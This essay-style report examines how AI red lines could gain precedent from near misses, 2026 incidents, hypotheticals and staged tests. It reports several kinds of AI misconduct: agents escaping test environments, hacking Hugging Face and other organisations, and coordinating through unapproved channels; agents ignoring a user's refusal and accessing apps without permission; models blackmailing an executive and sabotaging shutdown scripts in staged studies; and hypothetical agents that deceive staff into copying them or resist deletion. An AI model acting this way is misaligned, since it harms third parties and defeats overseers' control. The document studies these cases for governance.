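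These were mostly choices on paper, and people may behave differently when their own house is at risk. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened the American east coast in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Fran approached later that year and did not find one. A false alarm isn't quite the same as a near miss, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people always relax after a lucky escape.

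*Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* argues that the strength and content of people's prior beliefs largely determine how they react to unusual events, and that people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. Someone who already expects AI systems to escape will see a blocked attempt as a near disaster, while someone who trusts the safeguards will see it as proof that they work. An incident report can reduce this disagreement by stating which safeguards were left and how likely they were to fail, but this information is the hardest to get.

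### The near misses nobody survives

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the damage to American bombers that had returned from missions. They had relatively few hits to their engines, which was a reason to protect the engines, because bombers hit there tended not to return. The returning bombers are a record of near misses that underrepresents the most dangerous hits.

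AI near misses have the same defect. Companies will mostly record the attempts that their safeguards caught, so the record will be fullest where the safeguards are strongest. Tinsley has written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a reason to investigate near misses, but we can't infer from it how many near misses are followed by disasters, or how many disasters have no visible warning.

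Wald could estimate how many bombers were missing, but if a sufficiently destructive asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption had happened recently, nobody would be here to count it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this creates a further bias, in which people underestimate the risk of such events when they rely on how often these have happened in the past.

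Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, of which 100 suffer a huge impact. The impact wipes out the inhabitants on 90 of those, so 910 planets still have someone to study the geology. Only 10 of the 910 have a crater, so their inhabitants would estimate an impact rate of about 1 per cent. The true rate was 10 per cent, and the error is larger for more lethal events.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepted that people could never find in their own past an event that would have wiped them out, but denied that this biases their estimates the way survivorship bias does.

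To see how, imagine another set of planets, of which 1,000 are calm, each with a 10 per cent chance of an impact, and 1,000 are violent, each with a 90 per cent chance. Every impact kills everyone on the planet. About 900 calm planets and 100 violent ones keep their inhabitants, all with a clean record. If you live on one of these and don't know which kind it is, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is calm. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found no crater would reach the same figure. The people left on violent planets would be misled, but there are few of them, and any sound method of estimation misleads a few people.

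The calculation changes if you exclude your own existence as evidence because you could not have observed anything else. The clean record then provides no evidence, and the odds stay at 50 per cent. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, because of an example from John Leslie. If fifty marksmen fire at you and all miss, you should suspect that they meant to miss, even though you wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit you.

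If near misses could have ended in unrecoverable breaches, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence has practical consequences. Suppose the world has come through 20 such events, each with the same chance of ending everything, either 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The probability of surviving all 20 is 12 per cent in the first case and 82 per cent in the second. If Thomas is right, someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now be 87 per cent confident in the second. If survival doesn't count as evidence, that person should still think them equally likely.

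Thomas's side of the argument looks stronger, because it is hard to see how survival could be no evidence about the risk. But his conclusion gives little comfort about AI. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, and a few quiet years are likely whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. His argument also doesn't solve Wald's problem, because companies can still miss or conceal the most worrying events.

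### Wording and risk

Near misses are more useful for working out what a prohibition should cover than for estimating how dangerous a breach would be. Davis-Besse came close to a disaster, and its owner had also broken existing rules, because the plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants of the same type to inspect their reactor lids on a set schedule, and in 2005 it fined the owner $5.45 million. To take these steps, the NRC needed to know that the lid had been leaking, that inspections had missed it and who was responsible, but not whether the risk had been 2 in 1,000 or 3 in 100.

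The invented agent that rents servers could clarify a red line in the same way. Under the IDAIS line, no AI system should be able to copy itself unless people explicitly approve. If the identity check stops the agent, a tribunal has to decide whether the agent was "able" to copy itself. The developer will say it wasn't, because the safeguards worked, while the regulator will say "able" refers to what the agent could do without them. Either ruling settles what the word means for every other developer, and the tribunal can make it without knowing how often identity checks fail.

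Near misses can also help a tribunal lower the upper limit of the uncertain zone on the earlier 0-to-100 scale, which requires cases from beyond the line. The tribunal could rule on a blocked act at 60 because the block would have prevented any catastrophe. But it would have to agree that the act belonged at 60, which depends partly on what the agent would have done if nobody had stopped it. If the agent was only going to finish a slow job and release the servers, as in the shipping example, the act might belong at 20.

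For AI-enabled mass killing, investigators can often settle whether a near miss would have been a breach. If police arrest someone who used an AI system to plan a poison attack, chemists can assess whether the recipe would have worked, and a court can compare the system's advice with what the suspect already knew. Their findings would help define "substantially" in the red line on weapons without anyone having died.

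Loss of control is harder because the missing facts are about how an agent would have behaved in a situation that never arose. Its logs may record its plans, but they may be incomplete, and a capable agent might have reason to make them misleading. These near misses also come only from agents that the safeguards could stop. To find out what a blocked agent would have done next, investigators would have to rerun it in a sealed environment with the safeguard off, which is a staged case.

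## Have the AI incidents of 2026 worked as precedents?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how good two of its models were at hacking. It disabled some of their safeguards and put agents built on them into an environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI called these actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

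Hugging Face's security team saw so many simultaneous attempts to get in that it soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker, though some of the attempts looked clumsy. Up to 700 agents took part, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators reconstructed some 17,600 actions, and that the only customer content they found the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. Wolf said the agents stole no critical data.

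He also said that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from handling material about hacking, so the company had to use an open model that it could adapt and run itself. A breach can serve as a precedent only if people can work out afterwards what happened, which was possible here but harder than anyone had planned for.

### Which line did the agents cross?

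Russell and his co-authors gave breaking into computer systems as an example of something no AI system should do. By that standard, the attack was a clear but survivable breach.

The IDAIS red line on cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses is harder to apply. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have done modest damage, so it was a near miss if the test is actual harm. But IDAIS prohibited the ability to carry out such attacks, and agents that can spend days inside a technology company could probably have caused much larger losses there. On that reading, OpenAI's models had already crossed the line, and would have even if they had never left the test environment.

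Under Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, the attack was a near miss at most. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a Deviation, their mildest category, although people are supposed to be able to stop a Deviation easily. California's officials use the phrase much more freely. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The number of times AI developers had lost control of their systems by late 2026 therefore ranges from zero to dozens, depending on the definition.

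### A warning, a predictable failure or a contained error

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and presented it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human directed. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called it "entirely foreseeable", saying the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Both phrases appear in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

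These readings lead to different rules. Lawmakers should apply the red line to the systems, as IDAIS did, if the important news is what the agents can do. If it is how the company ran its tests, they should require developers to contain whatever they are testing.

OpenAI's own technical report contains good evidence for Bonta's reading. The company's agents had found unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they caused an outage in one of its internal tools. Staff at Davis-Besse had also noticed each of the reactor's problems without seeing what they meant together. In OpenAI's defence, the agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. But a company testing how well its models find unknown flaws should expect them to find one in the test environment. Both readings could be right, since the agents may have been newly capable and the company careless.

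The damage was small, and OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The incident could therefore be seen as a contained error of low severity. But it was the victim, Hugging Face, that detected and stopped the agents, and a victim with a weaker security team might have taken longer.

Investigators also disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face's team thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A tribunal would have to choose between these accounts if the red line depended on an agent's purpose, as a ban on seeking power does.

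Even simpler facts are in dispute. According to OpenAI's report, the company detected unexpected behaviour and investigated it. The state alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI noticed something odd without realising how far it had gone. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company says it used the model only internally. Courts have procedures for settling such questions, but no court has yet used them in this case.

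### Other incidents of 2026

Later in July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations and went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These were survivable breaches of the same line that OpenAI's agents crossed. Anthropic identified them itself, about three months after the earliest one, and made a further disclosure in October.

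The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 evaluation runs, or roughly one run in twelve. Company disclosures usually can't provide such a rate, because companies seldom say how many tests ended without trouble. But the institute is a research body with no power to penalise anyone, and its count doesn't establish which actions crossed a red line.

The Australian case concerns a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's lawyers allege in their complaint that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the alleged targets. If agents did read people's medical details, the harm to those people is irreparable, but Australia's courts and regulators are unaffected. The case then looks much more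 like the facial recognition cases than the start of a catastrophe. A privacy regulator could decide it under existing law without needing a theory of loss of control.

Smaller incidents that followed in the autumn may be more useful for drawing a line than the attack on Hugging Face. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a Meta employee who received a reminder from Muse, the company's AI agent, to answer a private message on the encrypted app Signal. As far as the employee knew, they had not given Muse access to Signal. This is close to Russell and his co-authors' example of an agent that spies in order to help. Meta replied that users decide what access Muse has. Anyone ruling on the case would have to decide what counts as permission, and when connecting one app can be taken as permission to use another.

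In the same report, a company called NewCore says that two of xAI's agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One employee had told an agent four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried to get into every app it had ever been connected to. All the attempts failed, so this is a near miss on whether an agent must obey a refusal. A ruling on a permission dispute like this would teach more than a ruling on hundreds of agents breaking into another company, which everyone agrees they shouldn't do, because the dispute is nearer the boundary. But permission disputes cause so little harm that few people will take them to court.

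### Has anybody ruled?

The companies were the first to judge their own incidents. OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models and said on 18 August that it had strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some of its training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent again bypassed internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

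These pauses were costly and may have prevented further incidents. None of them is a precedent, because a company that stops its own work doesn't bind anyone else and can resume whenever it likes.

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena, and told a conference that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In November he sued OpenAI alone. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, although several states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem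 every major AI lab has identified, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

No court had tested the state's allegations when the state filed them, and by early December no court or regulator appears to have ruled that any of these incidents crossed a red line. Parliamentary hearings and requests for information, such as those the European Commission can send to AI developers under the AI Act, bring out facts that a later ruling might use, but they don't end in a decision that other developers have to follow.

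The California case could still set a precedent, but probably not one about AI red lines. The first page of the complaint cites an unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, both much older than any AI statute. So the court's main questions will be whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and whether its testing endangered the public. A judge could answer yes to both without deciding what an AI agent must never do.

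The complaint is closer to an idea that experts discussed in London in December 2025, at a session on red lines that The Future Society organised. They suggested that regulators could start by holding companies to their own published safety policies. Bonta's office does this when it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments. This is a sensible way to begin because the court can compare a company's promises with its conduct, but it holds companies that promise less to a lower standard.

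A judgment would also carry limited weight at first. The case is in the San Francisco Superior Court, and decisions of California trial courts don't bind other courts. A binding precedent would require a published decision on appeal, which could be years away. If OpenAI and the state settle, there may be no reasoned decision, only a list of things that OpenAI has agreed to do.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. Courts sometimes count every misleading statement or affected person separately, which could make the total far larger. The order will probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

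### What the reporting laws would catch

A regulator can't rule on an incident it never hears about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds:

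- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

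Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the harm was far below a catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That leaves the clause on deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that elicit deception might not apply. But it is debatable whether agents that get around a barrier and use unapproved channels are deceiving anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. This is the closest thing to an official interpretation that the incident has produced. It implies that developers need not report an attack like this one, but no court has tested it.

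Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model acted on its own or a safeguard failed. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have accepted SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act won't change much when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, because its final version uses California's definition. An earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

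The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because of the infringement category, the EU and California could treat a case like the Medicare portal differently. If agents read medical records in an EU country, their developer might have to report it as a violation of people's rights. In California the same event would count only if it met one of the four definitions, three of which require that somebody was hurt or a catastrophe had begun.

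Developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice. The code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the developer's model. That provision fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in the American laws. It is less clear that the code covers an attack that came mainly from a research model its developer had never put on the market.

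### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what laws like these miss. They used rules from public health, finance and other fields to draw up a flowchart with eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They then applied it to ten incidents, asking at each step what people knew at the time and whether that would have been enough to decide. The flowchart led to a recommendation to escalate in five incidents, an alert in two and no action in three.

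Gomez and colleagues concluded that rules triggered only by confirmed harm give warnings too late for some of the worst risks. Suppose a developer sees its model help a customer with a biological weapon. The developer can't see what the customer does next, and the police, who might, don't know about the model's help. If both wait for confirmed harm, nobody reports anything. Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and when no single party can see the whole path. They based this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. Of the triggers they examined in the two laws, only SB 53's clause on deception clearly works this way.

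Their flowchart calls for immediate escalation when a developer loses control, whether or not anyone has been hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified on its first day. The test is limited because the same people designed the flowchart, chose the ten incidents and judged the results. Their method is also meant to count near misses, but it classed the only one involving a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, as needing no action.

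Another weakness they found is that officials assess incidents one at a time. EU financial rules require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause and report them together if the total is serious, but SB 53 has no comparable requirement. Eighty escapes from test environments could each fall below the reporting threshold even if together they showed that a company's containment doesn't work.

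Few governments have filled this gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference scored the two together, so even fewer may cover near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely track them to detect danger.

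Outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish. By the time California sued, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public, about a third of the number the state says the company admitted to. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

This is especially awkward for SB 53, because its main purpose was to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. To help with this, the law has companies describe their own safety practices and the government check them, which gives later lawmakers something to work from. The report recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious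 incidents, but the most informative incident of 2026 in the state's jurisdiction did not have to be reported to the government.

### Lines drawn from incidents without a ruling

The Future Society describes incidents and red lines as supporting each other, and they can do so without a court. Red lines define in advance what is unacceptable. Incidents show that a danger is real, signal that a line is getting close, and reveal where nobody had thought to draw one.

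Something like precedent worked in 2026, when people turned a lesson from a breach into a proposed rule without a judge. On 22 August OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This nearly describes what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The drafters of the Geneva Protocol had widened the ban on poison gas in the same way, after gas was released from cylinders at Ypres.

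The proposal also shows why Schauer worried about striking cases. An agent that quietly copied itself onto rented servers might not bypass anyone's security or take anyone's secrets, so monitoring for the conduct OpenAI described could miss it. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. The proposal also came from the company whose conduct was in question, which had an incentive to prefer a rule it could already comply with. That doesn't make it a bad rule, but a court would have heard the other side before adopting it.

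The London session had anticipated part of the July attack. The red lines that participants discussed included bans on hidden channels through which AI systems could coordinate and on giving advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. Seven months later, hundreds of agents were coordinating through channels that nobody had approved. OpenAI thinks communication between agents is not inherently a problem but can create risk. Somebody will have to decide which messages between agents are ordinary and which are forbidden coordination, and the agents' messages from July would be very useful examples for that decision.

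### Getting used to it

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that by the time AI systems tried hard to escape, escape attempts would no longer be news. Some events of 2026 fit that prediction. OpenAI kept testing after the agents behaved oddly in May. Meta called Muse's access to private messages "isolated incidents", though Meta staff had written more than 24 internal posts about things the agent had done unprompted. Pusateri defended his company against unfair treatment by describing misaligned behaviour as a challenge for every major lab, but that argument also makes each new incident seem less remarkable. The near-miss experiments described earlier suggest that people who hear of many escapes without a disaster will tend to take more risks.

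There is also evidence that the incidents have worked as precedents. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses, a state lawsuit and a request from OpenAI for stricter regulation of its own work. On 16 September, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. It also seems to have become faster at noticing them. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, whereas in July it had taken days. But the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. The rising number of reports is also ambiguous, because companies find more incidents when they look harder.

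Half a year is too short to tell which tendency will prevail. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring persistent problems the way banks monitor fraud, expecting some losses and raising the alarm when they exceed a set level. An AI regulator could do the same with small escapes and investigate whenever they became more frequent or more serious. The method is dangerous for a red line, which is supposed to allow no breaches. It would be safer to use it only for lesser events, such as blocked attempts, and to treat every successful break-in as a violation.

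That requires an authority willing to act on each case. Argenziano and Gilboa's point about reputation suggests that the early cases matter most, because companies are still learning whether anyone will enforce the line. By early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a penalty for a break-in by its agents.

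## Can hypotheticals and staged tests supply the missing cases?

Judges often find flaws in a proposed rule by inventing a case and asking how the rule would apply to it. If the answer is plainly wrong, the lawyer who proposed the rule has to rethink it. Regulators could test the wording of an AI red line in the same way, or they could stage the invented case in a laboratory with a real AI system.

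### Changing one fact at a time

In 1979 drug agents in San Diego searched Charles Carney's motor home without a warrant. American police generally need a warrant to search a home. They can search a car without one if they have good reason to suspect a crime, because the driver might leave with the evidence and people expect less privacy in a car. In *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, Ashley, Lynch and colleagues use the Supreme Court argument about this search to illustrate a common pattern. An advocate proposes a test for deciding the case. A judge replies with a hypothetical that suggests the test covers too much or too little. The advocate then defends, modifies or abandons the test.

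California's lawyer proposed that police need no warrant to search anything that has wheels and can propel itself. A justice asked about a vehicle that still had its wheels but had stood in a mobile home park for three months, connected to water and electricity. The lawyer kept his test, arguing that officers can't tell how long a vehicle has been there. Carney's lawyer proposed that police need a warrant for any place with the signs of a home. When a justice described a stretch Cadillac with curtains and a bed, the lawyer narrowed this to signs an officer could objectively observe. When asked about a van driving down the road, he added an exception for vehicles about to move.

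The police won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Carney* (1985), but the justices did not decide the hypothetical about the mobile home park. In a footnote, they left open whether police need a warrant to search a motor home that is visibly being used as a residence. They listed facts that might matter, including whether it is on blocks, licensed or connected to utilities. The hypotheticals had helped to identify the relevant facts, but a ruling on them would have to wait for a real case.

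Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, explains how much a hypothetical can prove. Suppose courts have ruled that a company does too little to protect its trade secrets if it only controls access to its premises, and does enough if it marks its product confidential. A company that restricts where its employees can go falls in between. Its opponent could argue that restricting visitors would not be enough, so restricting employees isn't either. This argument has "no more than persuasive force", because restricting employees may be enough even if restricting visitors isn't. The argument is stronger if the company restricted only visitors and the opponent says that even restricting employees would be too little. Anyone who accepts that claim must rule against the company, but a judge can reject it.

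Hypotheticals have a great advantage over real disputes because people can choose where to place them on the earlier 0-to-100 scale. They can put one at the midpoint of the uncertain zone, or well past the line, where a real act might leave no tribunal to rule on it. Five well-chosen questions would narrow the zone to about 3 points if everyone agreed on the answers. But this finds where people would draw the line, which may be past the point where disaster begins.

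Hypotheticals also usually start from a real case. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) defines the pure hypothetical used in American law schools as a variation on the facts of an actual case. The justices' questions about parked motor homes and tents started from Carney's vehicle. Someone drafting a ban on a kind of disaster that has never happened has to invent the original case as well as the variations, and may leave out the fact that would have mattered most.

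### Invented cases with official backing

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements, which set out American common law as a series of rules. ALI's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025) explains that each rule comes with comments, including illustrations that apply the rule to specific facts. The Institute's members and its Council approve the illustrations, but not the drafters' notes on their sources. An illustration therefore shows what a large group of lawyers agreed the rule means. Courts need not follow it, though *Relying on Restatements* notes that law students learn to treat Restatements as "highly persuasive".

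In February 2025, two days after the bans on certain AI uses in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act began to apply, the European Commission issued guidelines with practical examples of what the article prohibits. The examples include employers using AI to track their staff's emotions and websites using it to trick people into spending money, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on interpretation. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 still requires assessing each case.

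Lawmakers can also write invented cases into the law. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 followed many of its definitions with short examples. In one, a man who cuts down a tree on someone else's land, intending to take it dishonestly, commits theft as soon as he severs it. This settles when such a theft is complete, without a real theft having to happen first.

### A ban on self-copying, tried five ways

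Suppose a statute reads "an AI system must not copy itself to another computer without explicit human approval", which is close to the IDAIS red line on self-replication.

If an engineer tells an agent to install a second copy of itself on another company server, nearly everyone would allow it. Readers would disagree if the engineer had only told the agent to keep the service running whatever happened, and it had copied itself as a precaution. Some would say the instruction implied approval, because making a copy was a reasonable way to carry it out. Others would say the rule requires explicit approval, which the engineer had not given.

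Suppose testers put an agent in a sealed network with a second, unguarded machine to see whether it will copy itself there, and it does, though they never gave it permission. If "approval" includes deliberately providing the opportunity, the copy is lawful, and a regulator can't act on the result. If it doesn't, the developer has broken the law by running a useful test and has a reason not to run another. The IDAIS wording avoids this question because it forbids the ability itself.

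An agent in ordinary use sends a copy of itself to a server that nobody approved, and an operator deletes the copy within a minute. Most readers would call this a breach, however small the harm. The developer's best argument is that the files arrived but never ran, so they don't count as a "copy". Adding an example like the one about the tree, in which copying is complete once the files arrive, would end that argument.

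An engineer approves a copy and later tries to delete it, but the copy locks him out of the server. This seems much worse than the copy that lasted a minute. Yet the ban doesn't cover it, because the engineer explicitly approved the only copying that took place. No reading of "copy" or "approval" fixes this. The drafters were worried about systems that nobody can remove, but they prohibited only one of the ways a system can become impossible to remove.

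An agent falsely tells an employee that company policy requires an off-site backup, and he uploads the agent's files to a rented server. A literal reader will say that the system did not copy "itself", because the employee did the copying, and that he approved it. Others will say that approval obtained by a lie doesn't count. A ban on causing anyone to copy the system would cover this case, but it would also cover a publicly available model that people download because it is useful. The drafters would therefore have to limit the ban to deception or pressure.

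After this exercise, the ban might read: "An AI system must not copy itself to another computer, or deceive or pressure anyone into copying it, without the informed approval of a person responsible for the system. Copying is complete when the files arrive. Every copy must shut down when a responsible person orders it to." Another clause could exempt sealed tests and require developers to report the results.

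This is a real objection to step 2 of the argument, which says that decided cases come from breaches that institutions survive. The revised ban is better, and nobody had to experience a breach to write it. But the exercise was easy partly because the examples had settled facts. The writer of the backup story decides that the agent was lying, whereas in a real dispute the developer would say that the agent had misread the policy.

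### The case the International Court of Justice left open

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some governments objected that the question was abstract and would lead the judges to speculate. The court replied in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that it may advise on any legal question, abstract or not, and that it did not think it would need to write "scenarios" or study the various types of nuclear weapon.

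The judges of the International Court of Justice concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but they could not say whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. They split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president decided it with a casting vote.

Britain had given the judges a hypothetical in which a low-yield nuclear weapon, used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The judges answered that no government defending such limited use had specified the precise circumstances that would justify it, or addressed whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. They also lacked the facts to conclude that every possible use would be illegal. A more carefully drafted hypothetical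 could have specified the circumstances, but it could not have shown whether a limited strike would escalate.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argues that nuclear weapons could be used lawfully, if at all, only in extreme self-defence. In his view, the judges had answered the easy part of the question but left open that case, which was the one that mattered.

A real case might not have helped the judges much. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in 1963 a Tokyo court found that the attacks had violated international law. But the United States was not fighting for its survival in August 1945, so that ruling did not settle whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The judges also mentioned deterrence, a policy many states had followed for years. Those states were unlikely to accept a ruling against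 it, and there might be no court left to rule after a nuclear war over a state's survival.

The ban on self-copying has a similar hard case. Suppose an agent that nobody can delete is spreading through a country's hospitals and power stations, and the government wants to release a second self-copying agent to hunt it down. The revised ban allows this because a responsible person has approved it. Supporters of a red line would probably reply that nobody should have the power to approve such a release, and the government would say its survival was at stake. To decide between them, a judge would need to know whether anyone could recall the second agent, and no hypothetical contains that information.

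### Letting a real system choose

Staged tests can supply some of what is missing. The testers invent the situation, as a judge does when posing a hypothetical, but an actual AI system decides what to do.

In 2025 Anthropic had sixteen models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Several leading models threatened to expose him in most runs. When the testers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Explicitly forbidding the behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived and left the models few options, and said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

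In the same year, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models would allow a shutdown. It gave them a series of simple maths problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. One OpenAI model sabotaged the shutdown script in most runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in fewer than one in ten runs with that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined a similar set-up and argued that the models had been resolving a conflict between instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown took priority.

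The justices used this method on Carney's motor home, but with a lawyer's answer instead of an experiment. Google DeepMind's researchers changed one instruction and found that the change mattered a great deal. That finding would help a tribunal apply a rule that every copy must shut down on command, because confusion about instructions calls for a different remedy than determined resistance. The drafters could require developers to make shutdown orders override everything else, then treat any remaining resistance as a breach.

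Staged tests can also help define "substantially" in the red line on weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can give beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use an AI system, and compare the two groups' results. Someone still has to decide how large a difference is substantial, but they would have a measurement to base that decision on.

### Systems that recognise a test

One objection to staged tests is that contrived situations produce contrived behaviour. An inbox that reveals both an affair and a planned replacement resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model that learned from millions of stories may simply continue this one. A reasonable reply is that motive matters less for some red lines than for others. A system that copies itself onto a forbidden server while playing a role has still copied itself. But a rule on seeking power depends on what the system was trying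 to achieve, so it would be hard to apply to role-played behaviour.

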